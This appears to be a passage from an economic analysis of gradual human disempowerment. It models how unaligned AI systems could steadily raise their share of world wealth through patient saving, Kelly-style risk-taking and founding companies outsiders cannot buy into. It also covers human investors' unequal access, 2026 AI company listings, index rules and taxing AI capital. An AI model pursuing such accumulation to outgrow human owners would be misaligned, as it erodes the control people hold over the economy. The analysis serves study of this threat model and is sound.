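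*Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2022) treats the financial industry as an expensive way for people to share the risk of disruption, and its model determines how large the industry becomes. In the model, more disruption makes the shares of existing listed companies riskier and makes alternatives, such as bonds and other asset classes, more attractive. Owners who expect AI to be disruptive might therefore want to hold less of the ordinary share index and pay more to intermediaries, who could themselves be AI operators.

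### Companies that need little outside money

Millidge's second argument against passive ownership is that most growth in an economic transition happens in a few sectors, often brand new ones, and goes mainly to new entrants, so a fund that holds the incumbents misses it. Nobody today can index every start-up, or even every one in Silicon Valley. Outsiders' share of a new company also depends on how much of their money it needs, and Millidge adds that a growing company often needs little capital. Many industrialists bought one factory with a small loan and built the rest from its profits, and successful websites and apps left their founders with unusually large stakes.

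As in the table, the fall in the human share depends directly on the size of these stakes. If unaligned founders each year acquired stakes worth 0.5% of all wealth without paying for them, the human share would fall by 0.5% a year and reach half in nearly 140 years. If AI sped up the founding of companies tenfold, raising those stakes to 5% a year, the human share would reach half in about 14 years. Unlike a boom that raises everyone's return equally, a boom in new companies lowers the human share if people never had a chance to buy into them.

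As with the industrialist who overtook the duke, none of this lowers the human share if the founder is a person who merely uses AI to run the company.

Missing a few companies can be expensive when a handful create most of the value. Suppose 100 start-ups cost 1 each to fund, and four become worth 20 each while the rest become worth 0.5 each. An investor in all of them turns 100 into 128, a gain of 28%. An investor who misses one of the four gains 9%, and one who misses two loses about 10%. Someone who picks ten start-ups at random has a 65% chance of missing all four and losing half the money.

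Random omissions average out over many investors. It would be more serious if funds systematically missed the successful start-ups. This could happen because a company that earns money from its first month has no need to sell shares, while a struggling one asks everybody for funds. A fund could then buy everything on offer at a fair price, hold 96 of the 100 start-ups, and still own none of the four successes.

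Davidson's notes on gradual disempowerment respond to a paper, and one of its writers cited Millidge in the discussion against the idea that everyone could simply own index funds. Davidson replied that people could instead have AIs invest for them, as venture capitalists do for clients today. Another participant objected that the law already bars most people from some of the most valuable investments. A third answered that such rules would bind AI investors at least as tightly as human ones, so the rules would concentrate wealth among the people with access without favouring AIs over people.

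That answer is convincing for investors who buy from outside. It doesn't cover an AI that gets its stake by founding the company or by working there for shares, because such an AI never needs permission to invest. The objector made a similar point in reply, that AIs in a successful new corporation could copy themselves and expand quickly. The commenter wasn't persuaded that they would grow faster than people with AI advisers and the same access. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AIs will hold founders' and employees' shares.

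### The landowners of the Industrial Revolution

Millidge first argues that capital changes form. Before the Industrial Revolution it consisted mostly of farmland. Factories, railways and complex supply chains then offered returns that varied widely but were much higher than those on land, and industrialists who had started with little overtook the landowners. He expects AI to create new forms too, such as ownership of computing power, AI systems or minds. Owning most of today's capital might even make people slower to move into these new forms, because switching is costly and unfamiliar assets are hard to judge.

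The two arguments give different reasons why an owner might fall behind. If capital takes a new form that anyone can buy, an owner who falls behind has failed to diversify, but if the new form isn't for sale, the owner can't diversify even if they see the change coming.

In a stylised economy, land is worth 80 and grows in value by 1% a year, while industrial capital is worth 20 and grows by 4%, only through companies that existed at the start. After a century, industry is worth about 1,010 and land about 216. A family that starts with 1% of all wealth, entirely in land, ends up with 0.22%. A family that starts with 1% of both land and industry still has 1% without trading. The landed family therefore lost share because it didn't diversify, rather than because of new firms.

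Now suppose the original industrial companies grow by only 2% a year, and companies founded later supply the rest of the growth. The family that held a share of everything at the start ends up with 0.29%, hardly better than the one that held only land. It can keep its 1% only by taking a 1% stake in each new company at the same price as the founders. It could pay for some of these stakes with rents it has saved, but nobody has to sell to it. Buying a share of everything once therefore protects an owner from a shift between existing kinds of capital, but does little against growth from new companies.

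British landowners could invest in some new kinds of capital but not others. The third Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. Landowners generally owned the coal under their fields and could collect royalties on it without buying shares. Canal companies needed large sums, so they sold shares to the public, which landowners could choose to buy. But most early cotton mills were partnerships funded by family, friends and their own profits, and outsiders could not buy shares in them. Family settlements also often prevented the current holder of an estate from selling it, until a law of 1882 made sales much easier.

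Millidge acknowledges that landowners could have sold or mortgaged their estates and invested in industry. He gives no figures for how many did or how they fared, so his example doesn't show how much of the landowners' decline was avoidable. It is also a poor guide to the speed of any similar decline under AI, because the British economy grew by at most a few percent a year at the time.

An AI that wants to build a power station or a chip plant has to raise a large sum, as the canal builders did, and people with savings can demand shares in return. An AI that designs a drug on rented chips may need only the first few months' rent. The chips' owners would collect rent, as a mill's landlord did, but would own no part of the drug.

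## Unequal access to the best investments

Whoever pays that first rent on the chips may ask for part of the drug company in return. That investor is more likely to be a venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young private companies, than a nurse saving for a pension. So people who invest at the same time can earn quite different returns, even if every operator is honest and keeps no more than its costs. This is only partly relevant to the return gap, $\delta$, which compares humans with unaligned AI, because at present the investors who get the best deals are also human.

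### Why some investors earn more

Checking an investment costs about as much for a small stake as for a large one. Suppose listed shares return 11% a year and a group of private companies returns 16%, but examining those companies costs \$50,000 a year. An investor with \$100 million spends 0.05% on this and earns 15.95%. An investor with \$1 million spends 5% and earns 11%, which is what listed shares return, so anyone with less is better off holding those.

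Trammell and Patel say the rich can generally earn higher returns than the poor because of fixed costs. They think AI might narrow the difference but doubt that it will vanish. Once AI does the investing, people who spend the same amount on advice will get equally good advice. But someone with a hundred times the money can spend more on advice, and may not need a hundred times as much of it. This weakens the argument, summarised by Alexander, that everybody has roughly equally good advisers and so earns the same return.

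Private companies also tend to prefer a few large investors. A company that wants \$500 million can raise it from five funds or from 50,000 savers with \$10,000 each, and the five funds are much easier to deal with.

Investor-protection law keeps many people out of private investments even when they could meet the minimum stake. In the United States, a company can generally skip the disclosures of a public offering only if it sells to accredited investors, who must pass a test of wealth, income or expertise. The rule protects savers from fraud and from companies they can't judge, but it also excludes them from the private companies that succeed.

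These barriers do the most harm while companies are growing fastest. Trammell and Patel point to research that attributes a significant part of each year's growth to small new firms that expand rapidly, largely by taking customers from incumbents. Most of these firms are private at the time, so the gains go mainly to founders, early employees and private investors. Other people get a little of the growth indirectly, because listed companies own stakes in private ones and banks lend deposits to private firms, though depositors earn only a low rate of interest.

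Part of the extra 5 points in the example would be ordinary compensation for risk, since many start-ups fail and investors may be unable to sell private shares for years. A simple comparison of average returns therefore overstates the advantage of access.

### Returns, stakes and private companies

Trammell and Patel cite one measurement of how returns vary with wealth, by the economist Thomas Piketty. Between 1980 and 2010, America's largest university endowments earned outsized returns, and the returns rose with endowment size. Piketty attributes this to larger funds' ability to hire better managers and choose from more investments. Endowments are a useful test because universities all invest for the long term, so differences in patience probably explain less than they would among households. But the evidence covers only one kind of institution in one country.

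What households own matters as well as how good their opportunities are. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. In 2023 the richest 1% held 54% of American households' listed shares, the next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6%, and the poorest half held 1%. An average household in the top 1% therefore had about 2,700 times as much in shares as an average household in the bottom half.

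Those figures describe the size of people's stakes, not their returns. Equal access to good investments would not change these proportions, and it would not help people who have no savings to invest.

Access seems to have become less equal since 2000. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in that year to 19% by the time they wrote. Suppose private companies return 5 points a year more than listed ones after allowing for risk, and a saver owns only listed shares. The saver earns 0.4 points a year less than corporate capital as a whole if 8% of it is private, and 0.95 points less if 19% is. If the private share stayed constant for 30 years, the saver would keep nearly nine-tenths of their original share in the first case and about three-quarters in the second. The 5 points is an illustration, not an estimate, but for any given advantage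 the rise from 8% to 19% more than doubles the shortfall.

Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Outsiders find it harder to value an unpublished algorithm than a factory, and a company that publishes the details may lose its advantage. Large investors can send experts to examine the algorithm in private. Small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares, and the company has less reason to go public.

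Trammell and Patel also expect growing inequality to reinforce itself by discouraging companies from going public. Companies accept the expense of listing to reach many more investors. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, not many companies would pay to reach what they call "everyone else's nickels".

A poor person with a good idea can now start a company and keep a large part of it, so some new fortunes go to people who weren't already rich. This slows the build-up of inherited wealth. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are AIs, which are capital that people can own and pass on. The founders' stakes would then go to the AIs' owners, and other people could only buy in later.

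### Which AI companies a saver could own in December 2026

Trammell and Patel's example of xAI, which the sultan of Oman could invest in but American pension savers could not, is out of date. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which listed on 12 June 2026 and raised \$75 billion. Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026) describes SpaceX as a "rocket, satellite and artificial intelligence company".

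Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November in the largest public offering in history. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026), it sold 980 million shares at \$83 each, raising \$81.3 billion, and a further sale by the banks that ran the offering brought the total to \$93.5 billion.

OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it wouldn't rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). It was also trying to raise up to \$20 billion from private investors at a valuation of \$1.25 trillion, less than it had sought in September, because investors had been less interested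 than it expected.

An ordinary saver can now buy shares in Anthropic and in xAI's parent, but can't buy OpenAI on a stock exchange. Savers have been able to invest in Google's AI laboratory for years by buying shares in its listed parent, Alphabet.

Investors can also own part of an AI laboratory indirectly, through shares in listed companies. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than \$100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Together, the Amazon and Google stakes make up more than an eighth of the \$1.5 trillion at which the offering valued Anthropic, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. Anyone with an index fund that included Amazon and Alphabet therefore owned a little of Anthropic before it listed, but it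 was a small part of what they held. If a company worth \$2.5 trillion has a \$100 billion stake in a laboratory, \$1,000 of its shares includes \$40 of the laboratory.

Anthropic listed after most of its growth so far. One person wrote in an online discussion that they had turned down an invitation to invest when the company was worth \$1 billion. At the offer price, its outstanding shares were worth about \$1.1 trillion. Because Anthropic issued many more shares in between, an early investor made less than 1,100 times their money, but still far more than anyone who had to wait for the November listing. This fits Trammell and Patel's account of firms that stay private while they grow fastest.

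The terms of the sale fit their account less well. SpaceX set aside a fifth of its offering for retail investors (ordinary members of the public), more than double the usual portion. Anthropic did the same, according to Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026). Retail investors and index funds bought nearly half of the shares SpaceX sold. Small savers' money evidently still mattered to two of the most valuable companies ever to list, although Anthropic's retail portion was at most about \$16 billion of shares, or 1.5% of the company.

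Investors who missed Anthropic's offering and bought at the open paid \$111.50 a share, 34% above the offer price. The shares then fell below \$83 and later climbed back above \$111.50, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026).

### How index funds treat very large new companies

The firms that run stock indexes decide when a new company joins the list that an index fund follows. Until 2026, the main American indexes usually made new companies wait for weeks or months. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were likely to be among the largest companies in the market from their first day, so the index firms had to choose between leaving them out and adding them quickly. MoneySense's *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?* (2026) describes the firms' different choices, three of which are in the table.

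| Index | Rule for a very large new company | SpaceX joins | Anthropic joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell 1000 | Can join after 5 trading days | 29 June 2026 | 14 December 2026 |
| Nasdaq-100 | Can join after 15 trading days if it ranks with the 40 largest members | 7 July 2026 | 21 December 2026 |
| S&P 500 | Must wait 12 months, make a profit and have at least 10% of its shares open to trading | June 2027 at the earliest | November 2027 at the earliest |

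FTSE Russell and Nasdaq changed their index entry rules in May 2026. Nasdaq had previously required about three months of trading and at least 10% of shares open to the public. MSCI, whose indexes many global funds follow, already had a rule that admitted very large companies after ten trading days. Anthropic took longer to enter than SpaceX because it listed shortly before the December reviews, as Wang (2026) explained in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*.

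After consulting investors, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided in June not to exempt companies from the S&P 500's rules for size alone. It did relax the rule on tradable shares for its index of the whole American market. The S&P 500's rules matter because about \$16 trillion followed the index at the end of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 investors face new risks* (2026), roughly 20 times as much as follows the Nasdaq-100. Someone whose only fund tracks the S&P 500 will own neither company directly until well into 2027, and perhaps later. Anthropic lost \$104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly from a noncash accounting charge, and must show a profit over four quarters before it can join the index.

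A study by the bank Truist of 32 of the largest public offerings found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), which cites CBS News. A fund that waits a year to buy may therefore get a lower price. It may also pay a higher one, since a stock can halve and recover within the year, as Anthropic's faster swings suggest.

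Adding a company to an index quickly has its own cost, because traders know what the funds must buy and when. The bank Berenberg estimated, as Wang reports, that index-tracking funds needed to buy about \$19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month. If traders who bought early pushed the price a fifth higher than it would otherwise have been, the funds would overpay by about \$3 billion. SpaceX's shares had risen 50% above their opening price by the third day and fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq-100. Two trading teams at the hedge fund Millennium reportedly made \$3.7 billion in June from index changes, though Millennium wouldn't confirm it. This is a larger version of the cost Pedersen described when an index adds a stock.

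Even after a company joins an index, an index fund may own less of it than the fund's definition implies, because most indexes count only the shares that outsiders can trade. Anthropic first offered about 7% of its shares, and its founders and largest holders agreed not to sell for up to a year. An index that counted only the offered shares would weight Anthropic at \$81 billion, though the whole company was worth \$1.1 trillion. A fund with 1% of the tradable shares of every company would then own about 0.07% of Anthropic, plus a little more through its shares of Amazon and Alphabet. The fund would buy more as more shares became tradable, but at the market price at the time.

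### Whether the gap favours AI

None of this lowers the human share by itself. If a hedge fund gains what a pensioner loses, the wealth stays with people. This point was central to an exchange under Davidson's notes, which concerned legal limits on investing. Davidson had asked whether it would take fairly egregious misalignment for people to lose out if AIs invested on their behalf. The participant who raised the legal limits was thinking of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in these companies, and the participant suspected that this was an accidental result of consumer-protection law and rules that discourage companies from going public. Ordinary savers had therefore missed some of the largest gains in wealth without any AI misbehaving.

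The reply was that such limits restrict AIs at least as much as people. It relied on the claims that a person can qualify as an accredited investor much more easily than an AI can, and that a person with AI help has no disadvantage in skill. If so, limited access would reduce the influence of everyone without it, human or AI.

The share equation supports this reply and shows what it depends on. Let $m$ be the fraction of human wealth whose owners can buy the better investments, $a$ the same fraction for unaligned AI, and $x$ the extra yearly return on those investments. Humans on average earn $mx$ above the ordinary return and unaligned AI earns $ax$, so

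$$\delta = (a - m)\,x.$$

If the law excludes AIs more than people, $a$ is smaller than $m$, the return gap is negative, and the human share rises. If instead every unaligned AI has access, the owners of only 60% of human wealth do, and access adds 5 percentage points to annual returns, the return gap is 2 points. If the gap stayed there, the human share would fall from 99% to 50% in about 230 years.

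$m$ would rise towards 1, because people with access would come to own most human wealth. The table follows the three groups, assuming that everyone reinvests everything.

| Share of all wealth | Today | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 59.4% | 82.8% | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| People without access | 39.6% | 15.8% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Unaligned AI | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

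The human share never falls below about 98.3%, but the share held by people without access falls to nearly zero. This result depends on how much human wealth starts with access. If it were 10%, the human share would fall towards 91%. If it were 1%, the human share would fall towards about half, because the excluded people's wealth would become negligible and the human wealth with access would be about as large as the AI's.

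The table assumes that people and AIs with the same access earn the same return. If AIs inside a successful company expanded faster, as the participant who raised the legal limits expected, the human investors' gains could no longer stabilise the human share. A return gap of one percentage point a year in the AIs' favour would bring back the slow decline in that share. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence of such an advantage.

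The same participant also argued that being kept out of good investments, or cheated in bad ones, does much more harm when nobody earns a wage. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Without wages, everyone is in the pensioner's position, whichever side of the barrier they are on.

### Pooled funds and easier listing

Small savers can share the fixed cost of checking companies. A thousand people with \$10,000 each have \$10 million together, so the \$50,000 a year comes to 0.5% of their money. They would earn 15.5% on the private companies in the example instead of 11% on listed shares. To make this possible, Trammell and Patel suggest allowing at least some banks to invest savers' deposits more freely. They accept that this might require stronger deposit insurance, which would be an implicit subsidy. Such insurance gives a bank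 a reason to take bigger risks, because the state covers its losses.

Fees can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose a private fund returns 16%, and its manager takes 2% of the assets and a fifth of the remaining profit, like the private equity manager in the earlier table of charges. The manager gets 4.8 percentage points and the savers get 11.2, hardly more than the 11 they would have earned in listed shares. Berk and Green's model suggests that managers who offer something scarce tend to keep most of the gain from it through fees, and invitations to invest in sought-after start-ups are scarce. Pooling helps savers most when many funds can invest in the same companies and have to compete on fees.

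The alternative is to encourage companies to go public earlier. Trammell and Patel suggest lighter regulation of listed firms, heavier regulation of private ones, or different tax rates for the two, perhaps aimed at the kinds of firm most likely to grow very fast. Heavier regulation of private firms could backfire if fewer start-ups could raise money as a result. Earlier listing would also expose savers to losses from failed companies that private investors now bear.

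Anthropic's listing suggests that a need for money can bring firms to public markets, as a change in the law could. Anthropic had committed to about \$895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and held \$132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Private investors had supplied tens of billions of dollars, and it was still raising more than \$100 billion. Leading AI companies have many of the intangible assets that Trammell and Patel expect to keep firms private, but they also need a great deal of physical capital. A firm that designs drugs or trades shares on rented chips has the intangible assets without the same need for physical capital, so it could stay private for good.

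### Public wealth funds and Bostrom's proposal

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, so neither easier listing nor a pooled fund would help them invest. A public wealth fund could give them a stake, because the state would own the shares on everyone's behalf. Norway already invests its oil revenue in companies around the world through such a fund. A public fund would also be large enough to make the fixed costs trivial, and it could negotiate for private stakes, as Oman's sovereign investor does.

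Trammell and Patel argue that when large investors earn more than small ones, it is efficient to pool all capital. People would hand theirs to a few managers for a proportional share of the returns if they could borrow against the income and the arrangement cost nothing. If income were all that mattered, the state might as well own everything and share the proceeds equally. Trammell and Patel point out that this needn't mean central planning. AI entrepreneurs could still compete, set prices and try new products, each knowing only its own part of the economy, while the public received cash. In their view, the main reason to keep private ownership in an automated economy is that it spreads power as well as income.

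The timing of a fund's share purchases involves a trade-off that people worried about AI safety may find awkward. One suggestion in an online discussion was that countries buy only shares already trading on an exchange, so that their money goes to earlier shareholders instead of funding faster AI development. But a fund that did this would miss the years when companies like Anthropic grew fastest, and would own an average slice of the market from the listing onwards.

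The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more ambitious proposal in 2025, called open global investment. Trammell and Patel describe it as an extreme case of making firms public. The United States and other countries at the frontier of AI would merge their leading efforts into a few huge companies, or perhaps a single monopoly. Investors could buy shares on public markets, and governments would regulate the companies like utilities.

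Under the proposal, one or a few shares would cover the whole frontier, so a passive owner could not miss the successful laboratory by picking the wrong one. Shareholders would also collect any rent that a monopoly charged its customers, while people without shares would pay that rent and get none of it back. Everyone would be allowed to buy shares, but they would benefit only in proportion to the money they have.

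The person who had turned down Anthropic's invitation objected on different grounds. They had refused because they did not want to add to the risk of catastrophe or signal that another AI laboratory was a good idea. In their view, open global investment would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made that risk worse. A public listing lets outsiders buy only from then on, at a price that already includes the earlier growth.

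A defender of the plan replied that people invested under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating what they earned. Governments could still tax the largest gains, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above \$1 trillion or above 1% of a country's output. Tax rates near 100% would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with the plan. Another participant suggested that a laboratory's first employees could take a salary and no shares, but someone else doubted that the people who make such decisions would agree.

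The objector saw the refusal as a counterexample to strategy stealing. If an unaligned AI profits by doing something a person thinks is wrong, that person can't copy the strategy without doing wrong too. Some replied that one small investment makes no difference, since the founders would have found the money elsewhere. Others disagreed because investors were scarce in the early rounds and backing from people who cared about safety had helped Anthropic recruit.

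Passive owners face a mild form of the same dilemma, since an index fund buys every company on its list, including any that its holders disapprove of. Direct indexing avoids this by letting an investor hold the shares individually and leave some out, but it can lower returns. If the companies left out make up 5% of the market and return 5 points a year more than the rest, the investor gives up about a quarter of a point a year. If unaligned AI had no such scruples and held those shares too, it would earn that much more than these investors, and no change in investment law could remove the gap.

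## Saving, risk and taxes

Two owners can hold the same fund and earn the same 11% a year, yet one can eventually own nearly all of their combined wealth if the other spends more, misjudges how much risk to take, or pays a tax that the first avoids.

### Saving

People spend money on food, houses and their children, while an unaligned AI with a distant goal may spend almost nothing on the present. If the difference is 4% of wealth a year, an AI that starts with 1% of all wealth catches up with people in about 115 years. Patient investors also win in Christiano's 2014 model, but Christiano saw no sign that investors who save nearly all their income and choose their risks to maximise their share dominate today's economy.

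Trammell and Patel explain that savers' gains are currently limited because capital becomes less useful when there are too few workers to operate it. If the rich accumulate more, interest rates fall and wages rise, so part of the benefit goes to people who saved nothing. Once machines can do all the work, extra capital stays useful and this no longer happens. Anyone who keeps saving more than others, for whatever reason, then pulls further and further ahead.

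They conclude that most of the world will end up belonging to owners who start out richest, are the most patient (or save as if they were), invest most nearly according to the Kelly rule, which the next part explains, and are best able to commit to keep saving and investing this way.

Unaligned AI may start with far less wealth than humans, but it could easily be more patient and better at committing to a plan. Trammell and Patel think it may be much easier to make an AI stick to a policy than a person. A family fortune passes through a series of heirs, and any of them can abandon the plan. If an heir spends half of it once a century, the fortune shrinks as much as if the family spent an extra 0.7% every year. Today the next generation can earn wages and start saving again. In an automated economy, they think, a family could essentially never recover from a splurge, and they expect more people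 to use trusts to restrict what their heirs can spend.

American law requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel say this minimum will be close to meaningless when returns are many times higher than 5%. That is true of a foundation's budget, which would grow quickly anyway, but only partly true of its share of the world's wealth. Suppose a small foundation spends 5% a year, everybody else spends nothing, and the economy grows 22,000-fold. At a return of 10% a year, this growth takes a century and the foundation loses more than 99% of its share. At 100% a year, it takes a decade and the foundation loses 39%. The loss is smaller when growth is faster because the foundation spends for fewer years.

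Voters who spend more than the AI does could also use the law to close the gap. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals, to keep heavy savers from outgrowing the rest. If the state confiscated whatever an owner failed to spend under the rule, this would amount to a 100% tax on saving above some level. They expect people to try to pass off investments, such as research, as spending. An unaligned AI could do so more easily, since more computers may be exactly what it wants. The rule would narrow the spending gap only if it excluded purchases that bring in later income, and if inspectors could identify them.

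### The Kelly rule

Risk affects growth because gains and losses multiply. Suppose an owner can put any share of their wealth into a venture each year and keep the rest in a safe asset. Relative to the safe asset, the venture is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 40% each year, so its average return is 10%. But a gain followed by a loss turns 100 into 160 and then into 96, so an owner who invests everything in the venture falls behind the safe asset by about 2% a year in the long run.

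If the owner stakes a fraction $f$ of their wealth every year, the logarithm of wealth changes on average by

$$g(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+0.6f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-0.4f).$$

The Kelly rule, published in 1956, is to choose the stake that maximizes this average. Here that stake is five-twelfths of wealth, or about 42%.

| Part of wealth staked | 100 after a good year | 100 after a bad year | Average return a year | Long-run growth a year |
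|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 112 | 92 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 42% (Kelly) | 125 | 83 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 83% | 150 | 67 | 8.3% | 0% |
| All | 160 | 60 | 10.0% | −2.0% |

Staking everything earns more than twice the Kelly investor's average return, but wealth grows more slowly than it would with no risk. After a century with 50 good years and 50 bad ones, the Kelly investor has 7.7 times their starting wealth, while the owner who staked everything has 13% of theirs. That owner finishes ahead of the Kelly investor only if at least 58 of the 100 years are good, a chance of about 7%. Over 400 years, the chance of finishing ahead falls to about 0.2%.

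Trammell and Patel state the general result that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time. They add that this doesn't make the rule the best way to invest in other senses. Someone who dreads poverty should risk less. Trammell and Patel recommend unusually large risks for people who are far from the top and care about their relative position. These people will probably go bust, but they have no other hope of catching up. An unaligned AI with a tiny fortune might reason the same way, and if so it would most likely go bust too.

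DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that traders who underestimate risk could still seem to do well as a group, because a few of them get very lucky. Blume and Easley (2008) reply in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that this argument works only for an infinitely large group. In a finite group, each of these traders' share of wealth eventually shrinks to nothing, so the group's share does too.

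They are right about the limit, but it may be far off. If a million AIs each staked everything on a separate venture like the one above, their combined wealth would grow at close to 10% a year for about a century. If they pooled their winnings every year, they could keep growing at that rate, because separate ventures don't all fail together. The Kelly rule matters most for risks that hit every investment at once, such as a war or a general crash, which no index fund can diversify away.

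### Whether accurate investors win

The odds in the example stay the same whatever anyone bets, but market prices respond to trades, which changes who can win. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes their 1992 finding that an owner eventually ends up with all the wealth if they save at the highest rate in the market, divide those savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities, and nobody else follows an equally good rule.

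Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, went on to study owners who plan ahead. They assumed complete markets, which means that investors can bet on, or insure against, every possible event. If total resources stay within fixed bounds, attitudes to risk then make no difference to who survives. What counts is patience and accuracy, which they combine in a survival index,

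$$\ln \beta - \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{q_s}.$$

An owner's long-run share of wealth depends on the index $\ln\beta - \sum_s p_s \ln(p_s/q_s)$. In the simplest case, $\beta$ is the fraction of their wealth that the owner keeps invested each year. The true probability of outcome $s$ is $p_s$, and the owner believes it is $q_s$. The sum is zero if the owner's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Every owner whose index is below the highest one ends up with a negligible share of total wealth.

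Suppose an event has an even chance of happening each year. One owner knows this and spends 4% of their wealth a year. Another thinks the chance is 60% but spends only 2%. Their indexes are −0.0408 and −0.0406, so the second owner very slowly gains wealth relative to the first, despite the worse forecast. An error of ten percentage points slows the growth of wealth about as much as spending an extra 2% of it every year, and an error of five points slows it a quarter as much. An AI that forecasts only a little better than people would therefore gain much more from spending less than from its forecasts.

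An index holder doesn't need forecasts. In this model, someone who buys every claim in proportion to its total value and saves at the average rate keeps a constant share of wealth, no matter which other investors are right. Suppose passive people hold 50% of wealth, people who believe in the 60% chance hold 49%, and an accurate unaligned AI holds 1%, and all save at the same rate. With ordinary luck, the AI catches up with the mistaken people after about 190 years, when each holds roughly 25%. It eventually owns nearly all of their combined half, so the human share falls from 99% to about 50% and stays there, because the passive people keep their half. Sharpe's arithmetic implies the same protection over a single year.

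In incomplete markets, an accurate investor can lose out to a less accurate one. Blume and Easley give an example with an asset that doubles the buyer's money each period. One buyer knows this, and another wrongly expects the money to triple. This is the only asset, so the accurate buyer can't bet against the optimist, who saves more because he expects a higher return. The accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from half at date 1 to about 16% at date 5 and 2.5% at date 10. In a fuller version of the example, extra assets complete the market, and the optimist loses everything instead.

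Markets are far from complete in an economy that AI is changing. Nobody sells a claim on next decade's start-ups, or insurance against an operator that cheats in a way no auditor can explain. People who correctly judge AI companies to be overpriced may sensibly spend more today, and so lose wealth share to more optimistic savers. This can hurt unaligned AI just as much as people, since an AI with accurate beliefs also lacks markets in which to bet on them.

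The result also weakens in other ways. LeBaron, a finance researcher at Brandeis University, found that wealth moves towards the best forecasters when all investors care about the logarithm of their wealth. With other preferences, wealth ended up with investors whose forecasting methods were far from the best. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If you're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, which covers when a trader's share vanishes if traders differ in patience and also learn. The case above, where beliefs never change, has a separate proof that doesn't depend on that theorem.

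Growth matters more here than either of these. Blume and Easley show that when total resources grow quickly, owners' willingness to postpone consumption also matters. Suppose people own most of an economy that grows at 10% a year. Each doubling of their consumption cuts the value they put on a little more consumption to a quarter, whereas for an unaligned AI it only halves that value. People who expect to be so much richer want to spend now, so they will leave their wealth invested only if the interest rate is 20 points above the rate at which they discount the future. An equally patient AI that earns this rate can increase its spending by 20% a year, twice as fast as the economy grows. The AI's spending can thus outgrow people's because the economy is growing so fast, even if both are equally patient and equally well informed.

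### Too much risk or too little

An index holder keeps a constant fraction of all wealth only by holding a proportional part of every asset, but ordinary index funds usually hold only shares. Suppose the world's capital is worth 100, and companies have financed it with 60 of shares and 40 of loans at 4% interest. Three owners each start with 1% of all wealth.

| What the owner holds | Share after capital rises 20% | Share after capital falls 30% |
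|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 1.09% | 0.68% |
| Loans only | 0.87% | 1.49% |
| 60% shares, 40% loans | 1.00% | 1.00% |

Holding only stocks is too risky for someone trying to keep their share of total wealth, because lenders get paid before shareholders in a bad year. Bank deposits and bonds are safer, but their owners fall behind in every good year, which is probably the more common problem over a long boom.

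Kelly investors may want more or less risk than the market offers. When prices move in small steps, they ideally hold a fraction of their wealth in shares equal to the extra return on shares over loans, divided by the variance of that return. If shares earn 5 points more than loans and typically vary by 15% a year, a Kelly investor holds 2.2 times their own wealth in shares and borrows the difference. The wealth of someone who holds a share index grows 1.7 points a year more slowly. If shares vary by 30% a year, the Kelly investor holds only 56% of their wealth in shares. The index holder then takes too much risk, and their wealth grows 0.9 points a year more slowly.

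But an unaligned AI that borrows to buy shares needs somebody to lend to it. If people as a group owned 99% of the shares and 99% of the loans, the AI would have the remaining 1% of each and couldn't grow its wealth faster than theirs by borrowing. It gains from the people who hold only deposits and bonds. Borrowing to buy shares also pushes up share prices and lowers future returns, until holding the whole market carries about as much risk as a Kelly investor wants.

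### Taxing AI capital as a harvest

People could lose every share they own and still live off an AI economy if they taxed it. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, models the extreme case where a single AI entity owns all capital. The entity spends part of what the capital produces on its own goals, and this spending can't be taxed and doesn't benefit people. Each year the state takes a fraction $\tau$ of the rest for people to consume, and the entity reinvests what remains. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where a larger harvest today leaves a smaller tree for next year.

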